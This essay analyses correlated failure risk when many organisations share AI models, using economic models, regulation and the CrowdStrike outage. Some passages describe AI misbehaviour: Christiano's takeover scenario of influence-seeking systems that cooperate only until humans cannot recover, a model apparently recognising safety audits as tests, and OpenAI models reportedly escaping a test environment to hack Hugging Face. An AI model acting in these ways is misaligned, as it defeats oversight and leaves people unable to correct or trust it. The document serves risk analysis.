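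This evidence is fairly weak, however, because the Reuters report concerned cyber insurance, where policies usually renew every year and insurers can wait for a warning before they withdraw. Insurers may also owe less than their customers expect. According to Bolivar, Gallagher Re found that standard policies often don't address losses from invented answers, discriminatory decisions or contaminated training data. AI companies often limit their own liability by contract, so much of the loss would fall on the businesses that use their models. Some insurers now sell separate policies for these gaps, which gives the industry a commercial reason to talk about them.

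Insurance claims so far give little reason for alarm. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that AI rose from tenth to second place in the insurer's 2026 survey of business risks, while the number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses remained limited. Allianz thinks the true number is higher, because investigators often can't prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack or a bad decision. But a catastrophe would be much harder to overlook than a small claim, and none of these insurers or financial authorities reports one caused by a flaw in a shared AI model. The Zurich study's example of a shared dependency is the global IT outage of 2024, which came from a faulty update to security software and did not directly involve AI.

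### Correlated automation failure

The most extreme version of the argument is about a loss of control that people could never reverse. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, calls the event that would bring it about a "correlated automation failure". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a world that has handed much of its work to AI systems. The argument runs as follows:

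1. Companies and governments delegate more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it well. Eventually these systems help to run businesses, police forces and armies.
2. Some of the systems seek influence for its own sake. Training doesn't remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.
3. As long as people could recover from a widespread failure, these systems gain more by being useful than by misbehaving.
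4. People come to depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer recover. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well.
5. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave. This puts other systems in situations unlike those they were trained for, so more of them fail, and frightened people add to the disorder.
6. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems are still there, and people can probably no longer get rid of them.

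These systems could turn on people at about the same time, even without communicating or sharing a foundation model, if the same change in circumstances removed their reason to cooperate. Copies of one model would also be more likely to have the same goals.

Most of the fifth step could happen without any AI system seeking influence. Automated systems could fail one after another because each disrupted the conditions the next one needed. That might be a terrible accident, but people could rebuild afterwards. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that influence-seeking systems would remain, so the claim that the loss would be permanent depends on the second step.

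Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common because influence is useful for a wide range of goals, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. They might be rare because training changes a model gradually, so it could learn roughly the right goals before it was capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its results. Christiano considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear if developers did nothing special to prevent it, and less likely, though possible, that it would appear almost every time even if they tried hard to prevent it.

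People could also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carried it out. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People could not easily reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and nearly all the workers would be AI systems that opposed the change. In a comment on the 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such descriptions can make readers forget about force. On Shulman's reading, people lose permanently because AI systems control armies that humans cannot defeat, so a failure confined to office software would not be enough.

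### Variety, human fallback and early warnings

Real organisations use AI in more varied ways than simulations and scenarios suggest, with different contracts, instructions, tools and rules about what a system may do. In the freight simulation, all the agents used the same basic prompt, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the agreement on the first day as an upper bound. They don't know how much variety among real systems would disrupt that agreement.

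Christiano's scenario needs less similarity than this objection assumes. A hospital's scheduling system and a port's cargo system can fail in completely different ways, as long as the same shock disrupts both. Still, with more variety, fewer systems would fail at the start, and each failure might cause fewer others. If each failure causes well under one more on average, the disturbance dies out. Variety therefore makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

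People could also take over when the machines fail. This objection is strong today, because in many uses of AI a person still makes the decision, but it weakens as organisations reduce their staff. If a tax office has given the work of 1,000 clerks to an AI system and kept 50 of them, those 50 can do only a twentieth of the work by hand. Christiano found it hard to see how people could cope without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. The work may also become harder to take over. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that people now have to understand a field fairly well before they can use AI in it, but may later delegate that understanding too.

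If the fallback is a second AI system, it may fail under the same conditions as the first, which is the problem Dung and Mai describe. Zurich recommends that companies test whether they can keep critical work going, override AI decisions and switch to alternatives during a disruption. These tests would show whether a company still has a fallback, but it could pass by planning to use a supplier that all its competitors would need on the same day.

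Smaller failures might give people time to act before a large one. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and a series of worse incidents could persuade governments to limit how much they delegate. Christiano expected some AI systems to fail badly along the way, but doubted that these failures would be enough. People may not agree to expensive precautions without a clear warning, and if they become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

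Early failures also reveal more about some flaws than others. Whisper invents sentences whether one hospital uses it or a thousand do, so the first few hospitals can warn the rest. A system that behaves well only while people could still recover from its failure would give no such warning. Researchers can try to simulate the situation in which it would misbehave, but this fails if the model recognises the simulation as a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to do in Anthropic's audit.

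## When adoption outruns the discovery of flaws

An early failure can warn other users only if somebody understands what went wrong before they have all adopted the same model. The Stanford report used the phrase "aggressive homogenization", and the homogenization is aggressive largely because it is fast. Companies have sound reasons to adopt a popular model quickly, but each bears only a small part of the risk it adds for everyone else.

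### Why companies choose the same model

A developer that spends $500 million training a model for a thousand companies has to recover $500,000 from each. With 2.5 million business customers, the number OpenAI reports, it needs only $200 from each. A company that joins them gets a better model than it could afford to build. It also adds one more application that would fail along with the others, but most of the resulting harm would fall on someone else.

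Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can be worse off sharing an algorithm even if it has no hidden flaw. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

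Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If this factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

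| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and get 123.9 each, although they would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their recruiters.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiters, it could often hire their first choice, because the rival would have hired somebody else. A firm that buys the algorithm also leaves worse candidates for its rival when it hires first, and it has no reason to consider that loss.

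The general proof needs two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. And a firm that goes second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own recruiters, because it values an independent opinion.
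2. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, it does equally well with either.
3. At that accuracy, the firm gets the same result from the algorithm as from using recruiters against a rival with the algorithm. It would do better still if both firms used recruiters, because its rival would then be less accurate.
4. A very slightly better algorithm makes both firms strictly prefer it, while leaving them worse off than if neither had bought it.

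The loss occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy falls within a limited range. If the algorithm is far better than the recruiters, both firms gain from using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give cases where the conditions do not hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference whether the firms share a list. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's list than by using a separate, equally accurate one.

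The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one, total quality is about 4 per cent lower than with recruiters, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is more useful as a reason not to treat adoption as proof of benefit, since all the firms can choose freely and sensibly and still end up worse off. They add that such a loss may be hard to notice, because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

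### How many failures come before an investigation

Even when users notice failures, it takes time for enough reports to accumulate to prompt an investigation. Suppose a developer investigates a flaw after *m* reported failures, and users report a share *d* of all failures. About *m*/*d* failures then happen before the investigation, and faster adoption makes them happen sooner without changing their number.

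Many failures also take time to show. A security hole in a program may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and a wrong entry in a medical record may do no harm until the patient's next visit. If failures take *L* days to show, more of them happen while the early ones are still hidden. Let *R* be the number of uses per day and θ the probability of failure per use (rather than per application, as before). The total is then roughly

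*m*/*d* + *R* × θ × *L*

Suppose that *m* is 50, *d* is 0.1, *L* is 30 days and θ is 1 in 100,000.

| | A million uses a day | A hundred million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Failures needed to produce 50 reports | 500 | 500 |
| Further failures during the 30-day delay | 300 | 30,000 |
| Total before the investigation | 800 | 30,500 |
| Days before the investigation | 80 | 30.5 |

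The flaw in the more heavily used model is discovered much earlier, but only after almost 40 times as many failures. If failures were visible immediately, the total would be 500 in both cases. Fast adoption therefore does the most harm when flaws take a long time to show. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because users noticed the flattery immediately, and slower adoption would have given the company little extra warning.

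By the same calculation, shortening the delay would prevent more of the busy model's failures than making users better at recognising them. If users recognised half of all failures instead of a tenth, the first part of the total would fall from 500 to 100, but the model would still fail 30,000 times during the delay. Reducing the delay to five days, for example by having experts check a sample of answers straight away, would cut that to 5,000. Repair time has the same effect as a longer delay. At a hundred million uses a day, each extra day adds another 1,000 failures.

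All this assumes that somebody collects the reports in one place. Suppose instead that a thousand equally large companies build on the model, and each investigates only after 50 reports from its own customers. The typical company would receive its 50th report after about 500,000 failures across the whole market. By chance, one company would reach 50 earlier, but still only after hundreds of thousands of failures. Until then, each company sees a handful of odd complaints and has no reason to suspect the shared model.

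### The economic case for gradual adoption

The calculation takes the speed of adoption as given. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask what speed would be best. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. A more capable technology does more damage.

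In simplified notation, a sector should switch before any disaster has happened only if

*G* > *p* × *a* × *s* × *D*

*G* is what the sector would gain from the new technology this year. The loss to weigh against it depends on *p*, the current probability that a disaster is coming; *a*, the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming; *s*, the chance that the sector could not switch back; and *D*, the total future loss of a sector that is stuck. Losses in later years count for less.

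Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent probability of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and leave half of the sectors stuck. Multiplying 0.2 by a yearly rate of 1/20 and by one half gives 0.005, so a sector should wait until its yearly gain exceeds half a per cent of *D*. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Sectors where the damage would be smallest switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace. If output from the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and output from the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If output from the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

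Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows along with it. If the damage in a sector would be three times its output, and both technologies start at the same quality, being stuck would cost the equivalent of about 190 years of the sector's present output at the lower growth rate and 1,050 years at the higher one. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 per cent a year, so damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year counts for nearly as much in the distant future as today.

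These totals depend on the sector being stuck forever. If it could return to the old technology after ten years, they would fall to about 28 and 29 years of output, and the faster growth would hardly matter. Even ten years is pessimistic for a flaw in one foundation model, because developers replace their models much sooner. Permanent dependence is more plausible for the technology as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

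The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. In this model, they learn as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But users discover many flaws of foundation models by running into them, as in the calculation above. If nobody adopts a foundation model, nobody finds those flaws, and waiting has no value. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning through use could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They also note that early use might make a disaster more likely, which would be a reason to go more slowly.

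Several other changes would favour faster adoption. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, *s* would be zero, and each should adopt the new one as soon as it is better. If regulation could prevent the harmful uses, there would be less reason to delay the good ones. If the damage would be smaller than a sector's output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-growing technology should then spread faster.

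Delay also does harm, which the numerical example understates. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first a sector loses almost nothing by waiting. If it were 30 per cent better from the beginning, sectors where the possible damage only equals their output should adopt it at once. An AI system that already finds tumours doctors miss would start with a much larger advantage than that, and delaying its use would harm patients. Rules can also discourage work on new products. Gans (2024) cites research in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

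Acemoglu and Lensman make a stronger case when they compare what firms would do with what would be best for society. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, for the same reason that a firm in the hiring model ignores its effect on its rival. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Their example is a social media platform, which might profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow them all but could not correct the order. A regulator could instead let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt and bar the others from adopting until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, although the regulator needs to know roughly where the damage would be greatest.

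*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers how a regulator can learn from a system's use. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and after a trial uses its results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In the model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect.

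### Staged release

Developers can run such trials themselves by giving a new model to a small group and widening access later. In the example above, suppose the developer limits the model to a million uses a day until the investigation on day 80, repairs it, and then allows a hundred million uses a day. The developer finds the flaw 50 days later than with a full release, but after 800 failures instead of 30,500.

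Avoiding these failures means postponing about 7.9 billion uses of the new model, or roughly 267,000 per failure avoided. That figure assumes the model has such a flaw, but the developer doesn't know this in advance. If one model in 50 has one, the figure rises to about 13 million postponed uses per failure avoided. Waiting that long would be absurd if a failure meant a clumsy sentence in an email, but possibly worthwhile if it meant a death. Users also lose less by waiting when they can keep using the previous model, because they give up only the new model's advantage over it.

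OpenAI describes its own stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. These steps slow a model's spread before release and can reveal flaws sooner, but mainly common ones. If employees use a model 100,000 times a day, a flaw that appears once in 100,000 uses produces one failure a day, and 500 failures would take well over a year. Employees of an AI company are also unlikely to use a model as a hospital or a school would.

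Some flaws take time to appear, and a release stage helps catch them only if it lasts long enough. Competition makes that hard, because customers can go to a rival while a developer waits. EU officials have warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

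### The European Union's rules

Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a risk is systemic only if it "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which here runs from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of AI models' reach or because of harm to areas such as public health and safety.

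This is close to the Stanford argument, but the definition also requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An ordinary flaw in an older model might therefore fall outside it, even if ten thousand products used that model. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety, which developers can choose to follow to comply with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the Act's threshold for training computation could soon cover hundreds of models.

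The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation that provides a good understanding of their capabilities and limitations. This could reveal flaws sooner, because a company that knows a model's weak points can look for them in its own product. However, the minimum contents, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Annex XII*, are mostly technical. They include the model's size, input formats, licence and the origin of its training data, but not test results or known flaws. Developers must give evaluation results to regulators who ask. A developer could still tell its customers more, and arguably must if they would otherwise misunderstand the model's limitations.

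Developers who publish a model's weights and other details under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. That exemption covers some of the models that are hardest to repair.

Developers of the most advanced models must also test them for systemic risks, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Those who sign the code of practice carry out a full risk assessment before release and monitor the model afterwards. The assessment can reveal some flaws sooner, and it delays release until it is finished. But these duties do not limit how quickly companies adopt a model once it is on the market.

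Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This gives reports a common destination, which the thousand separate companies in the earlier example lacked. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A flaw that mildly misleads millions of people might never qualify. The article also does not require the developer to warn its other customers, so a problem reported by one hospital might not reach the others.

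Under the code, developers have two days after becoming aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to report it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These deadlines shorten the time between recognition and response, but not the time before anyone recognises the problem. When a popular model's flaw shows late, nearly all the failures happen in that earlier period.

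The duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, require corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would stop its spread at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

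Legislators postponed the rules on high-risk applications to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules would come closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to treat sectors differently according to the harm they could cause. Until the rules apply, the EU is supervising the most advanced models more closely than many of their sensitive uses.

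So far the Commission has relied heavily on what developers disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter arguing that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to check them.

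That capacity is small. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety code had supported a safety unit of 100. A new reporting channel may help by letting companies that build on a model tell the AI Office confidentially about suspected violations by the model's developer. If several of them complained about inadequate documentation after similar failures, the Office could notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. But the channel is for violations of the law, and a developer can comply fully and still have an undiscovered flaw in its model.

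### State laws in the United States

American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million.

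New York's reporting deadline is 12 days shorter than California's. At 1,000 failures a day, a repair made 12 days earlier would prevent 12,000 failures, provided that the report prompts the repair and the developer had not already begun it. These reporting duties could shorten the response to a recognised failure, but they do not slow the spread of a model.

These reporting rules are also less suited to ordinary flaws than to severe ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's law and the EU's systemic-risk rules, uses the term "catastrophic risks" for the dangers covered by California's law. An assistant that puts the same minor security hole into thousands of programs may never cause an incident that its developer has to report, even if the holes together cause a lot of damage. A rule that counted small failures across many customers would reveal more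 about such flaws than a faster deadline for reporting large failures.

Published frameworks have a more indirect effect. They state what a company has promised to test and when it would delay a release. A framework can slow adoption if the company keeps to strict conditions or if cautious customers wait for better evidence. But a customer who reads that a developer tests for dangerous biological knowledge still doesn't know whether the model summarises medical records accurately.

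Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal flaws sooner if the auditors test models or examine records of failures themselves. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they may find careless procedures but miss a flaw nobody thought to test for.

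Yearly audits are also slow compared with adoption. A model could reach a hundred million uses a day and be replaced before the next audit. At 1,000 failures a day, a flaw introduced just after one audit could cause 365,000 failures before the next. Audits are better suited to weaknesses that persist across models, such as a company's habit of dismissing complaints it cannot explain. If auditors persuaded a company to investigate such complaints, *d* would rise for every later model, even though the audit came too late for the current one.

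## One well-tested model or several different ones

One argument for sharing a model is that audits, incident reporting and staged releases are easier to run when there are only a few models to watch. Sharing also pools the money for testing, and one repair to a hosted model reaches all its customers. When companies use several different models, fewer testers work on each.

### Dividing a fixed amount of testing

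Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would make every application built on it fail. Each unit of testing halves that chance, because testers find and repair the flaw half the time. There is money for four units. A thousand applications can either share one model that gets all four units or be split among four models, each with 250 applications and one unit of testing. The table assumes that flaws in the four models are independent.

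| | One model, four units | Four models, one unit each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given model is flawed | 0.6% | 5% |
| Expected number of failed applications | 6 | 50 |
| Chance that at least one application fails | 0.6% | 18.5% |
| Chance that at least half fail | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that at least three-quarters fail | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Chance that all fail | 0.6% | 0.0006% |

Sharing one model reduces the expected number of failures to an eighth of the number with four models. Using four models reduces the chance that everything fails together to 1 in 160,000. The better choice depends on how many failures people can cope with. If a region's hospitals could not manage once half of them had lost their systems, the shared model would be safer. If they could manage with half of the systems working but not with only a quarter, four models would be safer.

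If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared model still does less harm than four models, with an expected harm of 6,250 compared with 14,375. In the earlier example of a thousand applications, sharing made this kind of harm 46 times as large, but there sharing did not improve the model. If harm grows with the cube, expected harm is about a quarter lower with four models.

These figures change if the four models share flaws. Suppose that 2 of the original 10 percentage points come from shared flaws, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. If the four companies run the same public tests, they all find such a flaw or all miss it. The chance that every application fails is then about 1 per cent, which is worse than with one model. If the companies run different tests and share the results, a common flaw goes undetected only if all four units of testing miss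 it, and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Splitting therefore works best when companies use different tests as well as different models, and are willing to report faults to their competitors.

Some flaws may also escape every test that people think to run. If such flaws account for 2 of the 10 percentage points of initial risk, four units of testing leave the shared model with a 2.5 per cent chance of a flaw, and one unit leaves each of the four models with a 6 per cent chance. Sharing still gives fewer expected failures, but the advantage shrinks from eightfold to less than two and a half times. The assumption that each unit of testing halves the risk is also generous. By the 3/*n* rule, four times as many clean tests reduce the upper bound on a model's failure rate to a quarter, whereas in the example they reduce the risk to an eighth. The Stanford authors worried mostly about flaws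 that testers don't know how to look for, and the case for one well-tested model is weaker for those.

### The dispute over Windows

Computer security specialists argued about the same choice two decades ago, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven specialists, described the dominance of Microsoft's products as a security risk. When computers all run the same software, an attack that works on one is likely to work on nearly all of them. Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

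The US Air Force nevertheless decided to make its computers more alike. It wanted all new desktop machines to run almost exactly the same versions of the same software. At the request of its chief information officer's staff, the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gathered experts for a workshop in October 2007. Their findings, in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), depend on how an attacker gets in:

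- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Uniformity helps against them, because experts can build one configuration carefully and use it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes them worse, because every machine has the same error.
- Trust attacks exploit assumptions about which machines are safe to deal with. Variety can make them worse, because an attacker needs to find only one weak machine to reach the others.

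Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead because the experts believed configuration mistakes were the most common weakness. They had no data on this and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. They also warned that attackers would turn to software errors once the configuration mistakes were gone. Their remedy was artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges a program in memory on each machine without changing what the program does. An attack written for one arrangement will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. A crash does less harm than a theft, but it can still leave a commander without a computer when it is needed. Microsoft built a form of artificial diversity into Windows Vista, and eWeek reports that Geer felt vindicated.

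Bruce Schneier, another of the seven, later came to disagree with part of the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he points out that biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties of potato or millions of genomes, while a company can realistically run two operating systems or buy routers from three vendors. He thinks two is little better than one. A mixed network can even be less secure, because an attacker can choose the weakest part.

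His last point applies to AI applications only when they are connected. If a firm's email assistant can give instructions to its payment system, using a different model for each gives an attacker two ways in. Two hospitals that use different models and exchange no data don't weaken each other. The comparison with configuration mistakes fits AI applications better. Many of their failures come from vague prompts or missing checks. A carefully built application that many firms share would avoid those failures but would still have the underlying model's flaws.

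### Making models differ on purpose

Artificial diversity for AI models would mean training several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when this is possible with only one dataset. Their answer depends on whether a mistake comes from chance events during training or from the data.

Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects a certain applicant in 30 per cent of training runs, depending on the random seed. If five lenders train on the same data with different seeds, all five will reject this applicant only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if the mistake comes from an unrepresentative dataset, every run on that dataset may repeat it, whatever the seed.

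Cohen and colleagues prove that some mistakes of the second sort can be avoided only with more data. In their example, a small group of qualified people is missing from the training sample. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. All the models trained on that sample may then reject everyone in the group, because nothing in the data distinguishes those people from others. Bringing the chance below one in a thousand takes a sample of about 7,000. Such models can have excellent overall accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

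The proof concerns models that sort inputs into two classes, and these are much simpler than foundation models. But it gives a reason to doubt that a developer could protect its customers by offering several versions of one model, trained on the same text with different random seeds. The versions would make different accidental mistakes but share the gaps in their data.

### The CrowdStrike outage

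On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The affected computers were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* reports that a CrowdStrike vice president had told an audience in Washington the month before that the industry could no longer tolerate systems with a single point of failure.

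The fault had been in customers' computers for months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a feature released in February defined 21 pieces of information for the software to check, but the program supplied only 20. In tests, engineers had set the twenty-first to accept anything, so the program never tried to read it. The feature passed a stress test, and several updates that used it worked. The update of 19 July was the first to require a particular value for the twenty-first. The program tried to read that missing value from beyond the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

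The clean record was very weak evidence of reliability, because none of the earlier tests or updates had used the faulty part. Repeating CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases would never have revealed the error, but one test with a specific value in that field would have.

The outage is partly an argument against monoculture. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so an airline with a mixture of systems would have kept some of them running. But the company's main remedy was to release updates in stages and let customers decide when and where to accept them. A crash is obvious at once, so even a short first stage would have spared nearly all the machines.

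CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. They were stuck restarting, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations to be online again. A company that hosts an AI model is in a better position, because it can repair the model even when its customers' computers aren't working.

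### Rejection by every employer

For decisions about people, the most common objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere, as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022. An applicant rejected by one employer may do well at another that uses a different algorithm, but if all employers use the same one, a single bad score could keep the applicant out of a whole field of work.

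Hedden and Raghavan, drawing on 2024 work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, reply that the number of jobs stays the same. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because when a firm hires the candidate at the top of the shared list, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. So the finding that some pymetrics applicants received negative recommendations for every position doesn't show that more people ended up unemployed.

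In an unpublished manuscript, Creel argues that it matters in itself whether a human ever reads someone's application, and suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan compare an applicant whom the software screens out to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but they think passing the first screening does little for someone who doesn't get the job, particularly if that person never learns that they passed.

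A shared algorithm might still be more likely to exclude an entire group, such as people of one race. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, a single algorithm seems more likely to put a whole group in the bottom ten than 90 different algorithms are. But with different algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Suppose two firms choose among Ana, Ben and Cal, and one ranks them in that order while the other ranks them in reverse. The firms hire Ana and Cal, and Ben is left out although neither ranked him last. If both firms had used either one of these rankings, Ben would have been hired.

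Which arrangement is riskier for groups depends on what people know about the algorithms' biases.

| What people know | More likely to exclude a whole group |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so any ranking is as likely as any other | Neither |
| Every algorithm puts one group or another at the very bottom | A shared algorithm |
| No algorithm puts a whole group at the bottom | Separate algorithms |

Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these cases is obviously the most realistic. A fourth possibility is that every algorithm is biased against the same group, in which case separate algorithms would exclude that group just as reliably as a shared one. This possibility deserves some weight for hiring tools built on language models, since similar stereotypes turn up in most large collections of text. If a bias does exist, sharing an algorithm has the advantage that regulators can trace the outcome to a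 single ranking. With separate algorithms, the outcome also depends on which employer hired first.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Their reply would be much weaker in medicine, because the number of correct diagnoses is not fixed in advance.

### What a shared algorithm fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that sharing an algorithm wastes information. In Peng and Garg's model of a job market, each firm's estimate of a candidate equals the candidate's true value plus an independent error. A candidate gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above a common cut-off. With many firms, the best candidates nearly always get at least one very high score, so almost certainly only the best are hired. When firms share one algorithm, each candidate gets only one score, however many firms there are. But the advantage of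 separate algorithms depends on how the errors are distributed. If occasional errors are enormous, hiring with many separate algorithms becomes almost random.

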